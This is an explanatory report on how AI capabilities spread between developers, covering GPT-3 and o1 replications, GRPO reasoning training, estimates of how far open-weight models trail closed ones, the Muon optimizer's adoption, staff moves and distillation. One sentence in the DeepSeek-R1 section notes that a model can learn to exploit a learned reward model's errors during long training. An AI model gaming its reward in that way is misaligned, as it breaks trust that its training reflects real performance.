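Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, traced the development of GPT-3 and eight similar models. DeepMind was the first to build a better model than GPT-3. It finished training Gopher in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but didn't publish it until a year later. Comparing the dates of the two papers would therefore give a lag of 19 months.

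DeepMind's researchers had begun to scale up language models before GPT-3 came out, so seven months is also an inexact measure of the time they needed. One of them told Cottier that GPT-3 gave this work an extra push inside the company.

Meta made the first successful attempt to copy GPT-3 deliberately. It published OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3, and let approved researchers download the weights. EleutherAI had also set out to replicate GPT-3, but its largest model had only 20 billion parameters. Cottier estimated what the original and Meta's copy cost, with 90% confidence ranges in brackets:

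| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All computing, including experiments and failed runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Much of the saving came from better hardware. Meta used Nvidia's A100 chips, which can be up to six times as efficient as the V100s OpenAI used. Meta could also use methods and software that other groups had published in the meantime.

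Cottier concluded that access to computing power was the main obstacle for most developers, followed by expertise in training large models. In a typical project, computing cost about 16 times as much as salaries, though the range was wide, and data cost less than salaries. He was 85% confident that nobody had publicly built such a model without the involvement of a machine learning company with more than $10 million in capital.

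DeepMind and Google already had the chips, the data and the engineers, but Google took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3 with PaLM. Rethink Priorities attributes both labs' delay mainly to their not knowing how useful models like GPT-3 were, or how predictably they improved with scale. Cottier ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the things that sped up other developers, ahead of donated computing and free training software.

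He also estimated that the OPT-175B project took only 78 days from start to trained model. So for most of the 23 months, Meta had not started work on its copy.

### How developers train a model to reason

A reasoning model writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. Chain-of-thought prompting can get an ordinary model to write out steps too, but that model has learned mostly from finished human text, which rarely includes false starts and corrections. In reasoning training, the model attempts many problems with checkable answers, and reinforcement learning makes the successful attempts more likely. A program can check the answers by comparing a final number with the known solution to a mathematics problem or by running the model's code on a set of tests, so nobody has to write or grade the intermediate steps.

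OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1 on September 12, 2024. It gave few details of the training but disclosed that OpenAI had used large-scale reinforcement learning on the chain of thought. Accuracy rose both with more of this training and with more time to think. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high school mathematics exam, GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the problems, o1-preview 44.6%, and the full o1, then unreleased, 74.4%. OpenAI showed users only a summary of the chain of thought, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

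DeepSeek had published the algorithm for its own reasoning models seven months earlier, in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is a cheaper relative of PPO. It does without PPO's value model, which is usually about as large as the language model itself. Instead, the language model writes a group of G answers to the same question, and the software compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The advantage of answer i is

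Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where r is the reward and std is the standard deviation.

Suppose the model writes 16 answers, and the four correct ones get a reward of 1 while the rest get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success counts for more. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. So the problems have to be hard, but not so hard that the model never solves them.

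The algorithm then adjusts the model to raise the group's average of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD

Here ρᵢ is the answer's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it, and the clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, raising a good answer's probability above 1.2 times its original value brings no further benefit until the model writes new answers. The term βD penalizes drifting from a reference model, as in RLHF.

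One drawback of GRPO is that developers often generate far more answers per question than with PPO, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on the others in its group (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025).

*DeepSeekMath* applied GRPO on a modest scale, raising a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. A learned reward model graded the answers, which could be at most 1,024 tokens long.

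### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek went much further in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), applying GRPO to the pretrained DeepSeek-V3 without first showing it any examples of good reasoning. At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, with each answer limited to 32,768 tokens and later to 65,536. Simple rules rewarded correct results and, separately, reasoning in the required format. The team avoided learned reward models for these tasks because a model can learn to exploit their errors during long training.

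R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Its answers grew longer, although the training did not reward length. The model also checked and revised its work more often, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, the team went back to the base model and trained it on a few thousand readable examples. It then added a round of reinforcement learning, training on about 800,000 supervised examples, and a second round of reinforcement learning that also used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety.

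The main reinforcement learning runs took about 198 hours for R1-Zero and 80 hours for R1 on 512 Nvidia H800 chips. Guo and colleagues put the total cost at $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip per hour. That figure excludes the base model and earlier experiments on a smaller model. Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* cites an estimate by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz that developing R1 from V3 cost a few million dollars, possibly as much as $10 million.

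GRPO reduced the computation this training needed, but it probably wasn't essential. When the team compared it with PPO on a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did much worse at its usual settings but nearly as well after careful tuning. Guo and colleagues instead emphasize the need for a strong pretrained model, hard questions, a reliable way to check answers, and enough computing power.

### From o1-preview to Claude 3.7 Sonnet

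The table shows when rivals released their first reasoning models. It includes scores on the 2024 AIME and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The developers reported nearly all the scores themselves.

| Model | Released | Days after o1-preview | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 12, 2024 | 0 | 44.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | November 20, 2024 | 69 | 52.5% | below o1-preview |
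| Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview | November 27, 2024 | 76 | 50.0% | 65.2% |
| o1 (December version) | December 17, 2024 | 96 | 79.2% | 75.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | December 19, 2024 | 98 | 35.5% | 58.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 20, 2025 | 130 | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, updated | January 21, 2025 | 131 | 73.3% | 74.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 24, 2025 | 165 | 61.3%, or 80.0% with extra computation | 84.8% with extra computation |

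DeepSeek's first reasoning model was a preview on its website. DeepSeek (2024) advertised it as equal to o1-preview on the mathematics tests AIME and MATH, and it scored higher on both. According to *Reasoning Revealed*, it also scored slightly higher on Codeforces programming contests but lower on three other tests, which covered science, coding and logic puzzles.

A week later, Alibaba released QwQ with downloadable weights. The programmer Simon Willison called it clearly inspired by o1 (Willison (2024), in *QwQ*). The Decoder's *Alibaba's QwQ model takes on OpenAI o1 with enhanced reasoning capabilities* described QwQ as matching and sometimes beating OpenAI's models in specific areas, but QwQ's GPQA score was eight points below o1-preview's.

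Willison (2024), in *Gemini 2.0 Flash "Thinking mode"*, dates Google's first model of this kind to December 19. It was weaker than o1-preview on both tests in the table. Google then improved its AIME score by 38 points in 33 days, according to the figures in *Gemini Thinks Faster*. The updated model was close to o1 on both tests but further behind on a broader measure. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (Jan 2025)* gives it 134 points on an index that combines many benchmarks, compared with 139 for R1 and 141 for o1.

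R1 was the first rival to come close to the full o1 on a wide range of tests. It was slightly ahead on AIME and MATH-500 and slightly behind on Codeforces. It trailed by more on Aider, a test of code editing (53.3% against 61.7%), and on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge (30.1% against 47.0%). According to Second Thoughts, early users mostly found R1 somewhat less capable than o1 but well ahead of other companies' models on many tasks.

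Epoch AI's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet* gives the model an overall score of 141, the same as o1. Its results on single tests are harder to compare. R&D World lists two AIME scores for it, and the higher one and the GPQA score both used more computation than the normal thinking mode. *Budget for Reasoning to the Token* describes one such method, following several lines of thought in parallel, as still experimental at Anthropic.

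Rivals therefore took 69 days from the September release of o1-preview to reproduce its mathematical performance, and 130 days to release R1, an open-weight model close to the full o1. R1 came only 34 days after the full o1's December release.

### Whether replication really took four months

Both companies had been working on the problem for longer than the four months between their releases. OpenAI had spent years on the research behind o1, and rumours about it had circulated under the names "Q*" and "Strawberry". Press reports about the company's leadership crisis in November 2023 placed the key discovery in the middle of that year. If it happened in July 2023, OpenAI released o1-preview 14 months after the discovery, and an open-weight equivalent came out after 18 months.

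Much of what rivals needed was already public. Researchers had known since 2022 that asking a model to think step by step improves its answers, and Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, described o1 as a specialized extension of that technique. By 2023 other groups had used PPO to improve language models' mathematics. On the day OpenAI announced o1, Jason Rute wrote in an online discussion (van Doorn, Topaz and Rute, 2024, *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"*) that the approach strongly resembled methods that already worked for formal theorem proving. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, in remarks quoted by 9to5Google (2025), traced Gemini's reasoning back through more than a decade of planning systems, starting with the Go program AlphaGo. Hassabis had an interest in presenting Google as a pioneer, but AlphaGo did combine reinforcement learning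 with search years before o1.

DeepSeek's starting date is less clear. Second Thoughts guesses that serious work on R1 began only after OpenAI's announcement, which would mean R1 took at most four months. But the same essay quotes the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who pointed out that DeepSeek's 2024 papers show it was already pursuing reasoning through reinforcement learning. The GRPO paper supports Hendrycks, and counting from that paper, DeepSeek took 11 months to reach R1. Both accounts may be partly right, since a team with the algorithm, the training software and a strong base model could have developed a preview in ten weeks once it knew which direction to take.

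OpenAI's announcement supplied that direction. Hendrycks argued that it gave followers most of what they needed, by showing that the approach was extraordinarily effective and prompting companies to form teams to copy it. Followers could also avoid dead ends, such as elaborate tree search. He estimated that a team that has the idea can replicate the work in a few months. There were also unconfirmed reports that DeepSeek had trained on o1's outputs, which would have been a further shortcut.

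Other companies may have been nearly as fast without releasing anything. Hendrycks thought it safe to assume that almost every leading developer had an internal model at o1's level by January 2025. A company can have a finished model for a year before the public hears of it, as happened with Gopher. If Hendrycks was right, the release dates in the table make Google and Anthropic look slower than they were.

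### Why o1 was easier to reproduce than GPT-3

DeepSeek's open release of R1 followed o1 about five times as quickly as Meta's open release of OPT-175B followed GPT-3. The most important difference is probably that DeepSeek could add reasoning to a model it already had, while Meta had to pretrain OPT-175B from scratch. DeepSeek had finished that model, V3, only a month before R1. V3 was roughly an attempt to catch up with GPT-4 and came out 21 months after it, almost as long as Meta took to copy GPT-3. The 21 months may overstate how long it took to match GPT-4, since V3 was probably better than the original GPT-4 and other companies may have caught up sooner. Still, the comparison is a reason to doubt that replicating an entire frontier model had become five times as fast.

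The first reasoning models also needed little extra computation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the time that several companies could produce good ones because all were early on the scaling curve. He expected this to end as developers spent more on reasoning training. The $294,000 for R1 is about a sixth of what Meta spent on its final run for OPT-175B. But if Mowshowitz's estimate of R1's full development cost is right, R1 may have cost about as much as all of OPT's computing, which Cottier estimates at $6 million. Cheaper development therefore can't explain much of the difference in speed, although many more companies could afford a project of that size by 2024.

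Rivals also recognized the value of o1 much sooner than that of GPT-3. In 2020 Google and DeepMind had the means to build a model like GPT-3 but did not fully appreciate why they should. When OpenAI published o1's large gains on well-known tests in 2024, its competitors were already selling chatbots and looking for the next improvement. Rumours about Q* had circulated for most of a year before o1-preview, but they were apparently not enough to prompt the same response, since no rival released a comparable model until OpenAI had demonstrated one.

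### Later replications

Alibaba reproduced R1's results with a much smaller model, QwQ-32B, released on March 5, 2025, 44 days after R1 (Willison, 2025, *QwQ-32B*). According to *Compact Reasoning*, it solved 79.5% of the AIME problems with 32 billion parameters, while R1 solved 79.8% with 671 billion. Alibaba had the advantage of its own earlier preview and of DeepSeek's paper, which described the training in far more detail than OpenAI had.

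In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind passed a harder test, achieving gold-medal scores on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants must write full proofs. DeepSeek had left proofs out of R1's training data because a program can't check them by comparing one number with the right answer. In November, DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, an open-weight model that reached the same level (Willison, 2025, *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-Math-V2*).

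The gap was again about four months, even though the method behind R1 was not enough on its own. But DeepSeekMath-V2 is specialized for mathematics and needed a lot of computation at inference to reach that score. DeepSeek also reported its result after the contest problems were public, whereas OpenAI and Google reported theirs within days of the contest.

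## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

DeepSeek's R1 and DeepSeekMath-V2 each came about four months after the closed models they matched, but both were unusual successes. Several groups have estimated how far open-weight models usually trail closed ones in capability, and their figures for 2026 range from about two to ten months. Much of the disagreement comes from using different tests and different rules for deciding when one model has caught up with another.

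### Putting models on one scale

A single test is no use for tracking this over several years. Strong models soon get nearly everything right on an easy test and weak models get almost nothing right on a hard one, so the scores stop showing which model is better. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore estimated the capability of every model and the difficulty of every test together. They fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

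score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ is the same one that turns rewards into preferences in RLHF. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%.

The scale's zero point is the difficulty of WinoGrande, a fairly easy test of common sense with an α of 1. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so the formula predicts scores of 86% and 93% on WinoGrande. On an invented test with a difficulty of 3 and an α of 3, it predicts 3% and 26%. Because the same capabilities fit scores on different tests, models that never took the same test can be compared, provided that enough other models took overlapping sets of tests.

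Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version as the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150, so a difference of 0.84 on the original scale equals 20 points. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, or about 13 points. In September 2026, Epoch put the pace since September 2024 at about 14 points a year.

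The formula assumes that one number can describe a model, though Ho and colleagues concede that this is not true. Several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on an image test, while some of Google's Gemini models did the reverse. Still, the index ranks models much as other measures do. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared the index with a capability measure built from different benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions.

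### From points to months

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time between the first day a closed model reached a given score and the day the weights of an open model with the same score became public. The scores come from a similar index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. When Moonshot, a Chinese company, released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, the model was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1. By December 3, 29 days later, the lag was 93 days, although neither model had changed.

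A lag like this is the age of the closed model that the best open one now matches. People who worry about dangerous capabilities usually want to know how long an open model will take to match today's best closed one, and nobody can measure that until it happens.

Epoch AI's estimates seem to show open models gaining on closed ones and then slipping back slightly. In late 2024 it put the lag at about a year. In October 2025 it reported an average lag of 3.5 months and a gap of about 7 points. In May 2026 it reported an average lag of four months and an average gap of 8 points since January.

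The drop from a year to three months comes mostly from a change of method. The first estimate was made before the index existed and was based on separate benchmarks and training compute. The second is an average over January 2023 to October 2025, which includes late 2024. If open models had been a year behind for most of that period, the average could hardly have been 3.5 months. The later rise to four months is too small to mean much, since the 90% confidence interval for the October figure ran from 1.1 to 5.3 months.

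The lag also varies a lot around the average. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, but Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

### Why 8 points can mean four months or seven

At 14 points a year, closed models take nearly seven months to gain 8 points, but Epoch found an average lag of four months for the same period.

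Most of the difference comes from how near-ties are counted. Index scores are uncertain, so Epoch AI recalculated them many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of these recalculations, which means a model that was probably somewhat worse could still qualify. The 8-point gap is the best closed score minus the best open score, averaged over the days in the period, with no allowance for uncertainty.

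Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025, so by a strict comparison Kimi was at least five months behind. But their plausible ranges overlap, from 148.4 to 159.3 for Kimi and from 150.8 to 161.4 for Gemini, so the rule might well count them as tied.

When Epoch required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the average lag grew to six months. The remaining difference of about one month is within the margin of error, since the confidence interval for the gap was 7 to 11 points, or six to nine months at 14 points a year. The closed frontier also rises in jumps, so its pace over a short period may not match the long-run pace.

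Six months is the better central estimate. Allowing for ties is a reasonable way to test whether an open model could plausibly have caught up, but it can only shorten the estimated lag.

### Estimates that disagree

Other estimates from 2026 use different tests. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured hacking skills in July. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on a cybersecurity version of Epoch's index. Epoch also tested whether models could follow furniture assembly in photographs (Epoch AI, *Open-weight models*). In June, yaroslavvb (2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*) calculated lags from another Artificial Analysis index. A further comparison recorded, for each of 17 benchmarks, how long after a closed model an open one passed each score threshold.

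| Estimate | Date | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: general index | January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 by strict comparison |
| Comparison of 17 benchmarks: public tests | 2026 | 4 to 6 |
| Comparison of 17 benchmarks: private tests | 2026 | 8 to 10 |
| yaroslavvb: GLM-5.2, general index | June 2026 | 3.4 |
| AISI: GLM-5.2, short hacking tasks | July 2026 | 4 |
| AISI: GLM-5.2, simulated network attacks | July 2026 | nearly 7 |
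| Epoch AI: furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 |
| Mantell and Stewart: GLM-5.3, cyber index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka: Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | December 2026 | 3 |
| Raschka: Amazon's Ergo, general index | December 2026 | 6 |

The last two rows differ because they cover different developers. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model in the world, and Ergo was the best one from the United States.

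Even for one model, the lag depends heavily on the test. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched four-month-old closed models on AISI's 70 short tasks. On a simulated company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months old. A complete attack on that network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

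DeepSeek-V3 is a more extreme case. yaroslavvb calculates that it was 9.8 months behind in December 2024, level with Claude 3 Opus. On the October 2025 version of Epoch's index, V3 scored 132.3. The best closed score had been 130 until September 2024, so V3 trailed by about 3.5 months. The Artificial Analysis index applies today's hard tests to every model, so older models score low and their order is partly noise, as yaroslavvb warns.

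### Public tests and unreleased models

The gap between scores on public and private tests suggests that open-weight developers tune their models to the public ones. A developer can build training tasks that closely resemble a well-known benchmark, or fail to remove its questions from the training data, but neither helps much on a test that outsiders have never seen. According to Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmark scores than American closed developers do, because they need to look close to the frontier to attract money and users.

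Private tests may overstate the gap. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose software sometimes makes a model perform slightly worse. OpenAI also had access to part of one private mathematics benchmark, which could have raised closed models' scores. These effects probably don't account for a difference of about four months, but nobody has measured them well enough to be sure.

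Estimates based on released models have the opposite problem, because a closed developer may have finished a much stronger model and not released it. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, write that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. If Anthropic's Mythos finished in mid-February 2026, as they assume, the public got Claude Fable 5 about 114 days later. Ergo was 175 days behind Fable 5 by release date, so it would be 289 days behind that earlier date. (Amazon must also have had Ergo for some time before releasing it, which would bring the figure down again.)

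Dario Amodei, who as head of Anthropic can see unreleased models, said in May 2026 that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). His estimate is closer to the results of the private tests than to those of the public ones. But it is weak evidence, because it is a single remark and his company competes with the Chinese developers.

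A developer can also hold a capability back on purpose. Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits before releasing its weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A cybersecurity test of the released model would therefore overstate how far behind Moonshot was.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

Cloutier and colleagues argue that open models catch up about twice as fast in each new era. They chose a leading closed model for each of three eras and compared open models with it on tests from the period. Open models needed about 8.5 months to match o1, and in the current era of AI agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months. But an open model took six months to pass GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, and by that measure the catch-up time fell by less than a third. Three eras, each measured from one hand-picked model, can't establish that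 the catch-up time regularly halves.

The figure for o1 also depends heavily on what counts as catching up. Raschka puts R1 130 days behind because it reached the level of o1-preview. Cloutier and colleagues found that R1 fell well short of o1 on their tests, so they measured the lag up to DeepSeek's release of an improved version in May 2025.

AISI's results suggest that the gap has narrowed somewhat in cybersecurity, where the lag had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. But the comparison of 17 benchmarks found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and had since grown on both public and private tests. The evidence is mixed, so the safest reading is that the lag has stayed at several months since 2025, with no clear trend.

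### What the lag says about techniques

Test scores depend on a developer's compute and data, and on distillation from other companies' models, as well as on its techniques. A six-month lag in scores therefore doesn't show how long techniques take to spread beyond closed companies. A developer can use the same techniques as those companies and still trail them, or catch up without using those techniques.

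An open-weight model can trail closed ones by only a short time without using the same techniques, and Llama 3.1 405B is the clearest example. It was only 71 days behind by Raschka's measure, but Meta built it as a dense model when Google and probably OpenAI had already moved to mixture-of-experts. Meta made up for this with a very large training run. The 71 days therefore do not measure how long Meta took to adopt mixture-of-experts, one of its rivals' most important methods.

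R1 and Kimi K3 also had short lags, of 130 and 95 days. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* attributes R1's to a laboratory switching very quickly to a new kind of training, and K3's to scaling up known methods. With 2.8 trillion parameters, K3 was by far the largest open-weight model when Moonshot announced it, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Its successor, K3.1 Pro, was apparently built on the same base, with much more reinforcement learning. The lag at release fell to 64 days, and more compute may explain most of the drop.

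A long lag is equally poor evidence of secrecy. OpenAI described GPT-3's design publicly, yet Meta took 23 months to release an open copy. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher than Amazon's Ergo, four weeks before Ergo came out. Closed developers' secrets therefore can't have been an absolute barrier to reaching Ergo's score.

Compute figures provide some indirect evidence that useful know-how reaches open developers. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations and training GPT-5 about 6.6 × 10²⁵, but calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi came out less than six months after GPT-5 and, with about an eleventh of the compute, scored 148.2 to GPT-5's 150. Moonshot must have got far more from each operation. Better techniques could explain this, but so could better data or training on the outputs of stronger models (distillation). Interconnects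 calls it surprising that closed developers' advantage in compute has not widened the gap, and describes distillation as helpful to the Chinese companies but "not a panacea".

The capability lag is more useful for estimating how long a closed developer's lead lasts, however its rivals catch up. But an average over ordinary years may underestimate the lead from a future breakthrough. AISI warned that GLM-5.2's match with models from February 2026 did not show that open models would soon repeat the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. By October, six months later, the best open-weight model scored 160 on Epoch's cyber index, according to Mantell and Stewart, still below GPT-5.5 at 162 and Mythos Preview at 165. The best closed models had reached 171 by then.

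## How techniques spread: papers, libraries, people and model outputs

Rivals can read a published paper to learn how a technique works, but they still need working code, settings that suit a large model, and a reason to spend computing time on it. They can get these from shared software libraries and from researchers who change employers. They can also skip implementing the technique and train on the outputs of a model that was built with it.

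### Muon's route into the shared libraries

Muon is an optimizer, an alternative to AdamW for adjusting a model's weights in training. AdamW scales the change to each weight separately, while Muon works on a whole weight matrix at once. Any proposed change M factors as

M = UΣVᵀ

where U and V hold directions and Σ holds the size of the change along each of them. Muon uses UVᵀ instead, which makes all the sizes equal to one. If the sizes were 3 and 0.1, the original update would change the matrix 30 times as much in one direction as in the other, but Muon changes it equally in both. Computing the factors exactly would be slow. Muon therefore approximates the result, usually in five rounds of three matrix multiplications each.

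| Date | Event | Months after the first publication |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Keller Jordan and colleagues publish Muon in a blog post | 0 |
| February 2025 | Moonshot publishes a study of Muon on larger language models | 4 |
| July 2025 | Moonshot releases Kimi K2, trained with Muon | 9 |
| August 2025 | A reviewer approves Muon for the DeepSpeed library | 10 |
| October 2025 | PyTorch 2.9 includes Muon | 12 |
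| October 2026 | Most leading open mixture-of-experts models use Muon | 24 |

The first date comes from *Muon Optimizer*, a history of the method, and the last from *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (Hernanz, 2026). If Kimi K2 counts as a frontier system, Muon took at most nine months to be used in one. It took at most 24 months to become the default in open-weight models, and the time for closed models is unknown.

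Moonshot trained Kimi K2 before DeepSpeed or PyTorch offered Muon, so these libraries can't explain the first use. Existing software could even make Muon harder to use. DeepSpeed flattened each weight matrix into a long list of numbers and divided the list among chips. AdamW can work with such a list, but Muon needs the matrix. In August 2025 the contributors pengdurice and PKUWZP proposed applying Muon just before the flattening (*Enabling Muon Optimizer in DeepSpeed*). Their code didn't yet cover stage 3, in which DeepSpeed also splits the weights themselves among chips.

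According to *Dion3* (2026), Moonshot had some luck because older releases of PyTorch and Megatron-LM divided the data in a way that left most matrices whole on one chip. Newer releases have dropped that layout. NVIDIA later built a replacement into Megatron Core that assigns whole layers to each chip. In NVIDIA's tests, training with Muon was only about 2% slower than with AdamW for Kimi K2, and about 4% slower for a smaller Qwen3 model.

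Because libraries such as PyTorch include Muon, a developer can try it by changing a few settings. PyTorch has an option that scales Muon's updates to match AdamW's. DeepSeek also scaled Muon's updates to match AdamW's in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), so that it could reuse settings it had already tuned. The libraries therefore probably shortened Muon's default lag, although Moonshot's success with a trillion-parameter model also gave others a reason to try it.

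PyTorch included the first version of FlashAttention ten months after its paper, whereas PyTorch 2.11 supported FlashAttention-4 in March 2026, the same month its paper came out. However, FlashAttention-4's developers had released code months before the paper, so PyTorch's support still came months after the technique became public.

Libraries can also supply details that papers leave out. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* lists post-training papers with the settings that reproduce them in its TRL library. The paper that introduced GRPO didn't specify these settings, so Hugging Face took them from DeepSeek's later paper on R1. For a related method, GSPO, Hugging Face took one setting from a comment on another library's code.

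Developers who adopt a ready-made setting still have to decide where to use it. The leading developers disagree about whether to train the router in a mixture-of-experts model with Muon. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai apparently do, while Alibaba's Qwen team chose AdamW for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next because Muon had made the router unstable early in training. Hernanz found that moving the router to AdamW made small models slightly worse. But those models had 50 to 2,000 times fewer active parameters than these developers' models, so a developer of a large model would still have to test both optimizers.

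### Researchers who change employers

People who have trained large models know which ideas failed and which settings mattered, and much of this never appears in a paper. They can take that knowledge to a rival. California law voids most non-compete clauses, so companies there generally can't stop a researcher from joining a competitor, though they can still sue over trade secrets.

Some of the researchers who changed companies in 2026 had invented techniques that the whole field now uses. Barret Zoph, a co-author of the Switch Transformer paper, was among several researchers who left the start-up Thinking Machines for OpenAI in January (Fortune, 2026). Keenable's *The talent war runs one way* reports that Noam Shazeer, who had worked on the transformer, mixture-of-experts layers, multi-query attention and SwiGLU, went from Google DeepMind to OpenAI in June. OpenAI could already read their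 papers, so anything it gained by hiring them was probably knowledge of newer, unpublished work and judgment about what to try next.

Data on larger numbers of staff show uneven movement between labs. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks over 650 million professionals, found that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic engineers were to leave for OpenAI. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was almost 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor, according to Fortune (2025). More recent figures from the data firm Zeki, reported by Fortune (2026), show that 25% of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind over 12 months went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, so at least 60% joined a direct competitor.

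Such flows could shorten lags between the leading American companies, but the figures don't show what knowledge people brought with them or whether it made any technique arrive sooner. The figures also suggest that know-how moves mostly to a few companies instead of spreading evenly. Staff movement explains even less about Chinese developers, which Fortune notes don't compete for the same talent. Most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

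Trade-secret law has proved hard to use against a former employee's new employer. On June 15, 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco dismissed xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing its trade secrets. The judge said xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to misappropriate them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that xAI had already revised its complaint once and still had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information. The judge did not allow another revision. A company bringing such a case has to show what its rival knew and did, which is difficult when the rival keeps its methods private.

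### Training on another model's outputs

Distillation lets a developer copy some of a model's abilities without finding out how its maker produced them. *O1 Replication Journey* (Huang, Zou et al., 2024) demonstrated this 74 days after OpenAI announced o1-preview. The team, mainly at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, had first tried to produce long chains of reasoning through tree search, in which a program explores many solution paths. That was expensive, so they asked o1 to solve problems and trained another model on its answers.

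The researchers started with Qwen2.5-Math-72B, an open-weight model already strong at mathematics. They collected olympiad-level problems and kept those with numerical answers, leaving out proofs and anything that needed an image. To teach the model to write longer, more detailed solutions, they first fine-tuned it on existing solutions that GPT-4o mini had expanded in that style. They then fine-tuned it on tens of thousands of long solutions from o1. They used no reinforcement learning.

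| Model | AIME 2024 problems solved | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 of 30 | 85.5% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen model | 13 of 30 | 87.2% |
| o1-mini | 21 of 30 | 90.0% |

A lead of one problem out of 30 could easily be chance, but the fine-tuned model was at least close to o1-preview on these two tests. It was well behind o1-mini, which may have been its teacher, since the paper at one point calls the fine-tuned model "the distilled O1-mini model". OpenAI hid o1's full chain of thought, but that didn't prevent the copying. Huang and colleagues warned that many groups were using distillation without saying so, and that distilled models can be limited by their teachers. A group that didn't disclose its distillation could appear to have reproduced OpenAI's technique when it had reproduced only some of the results.

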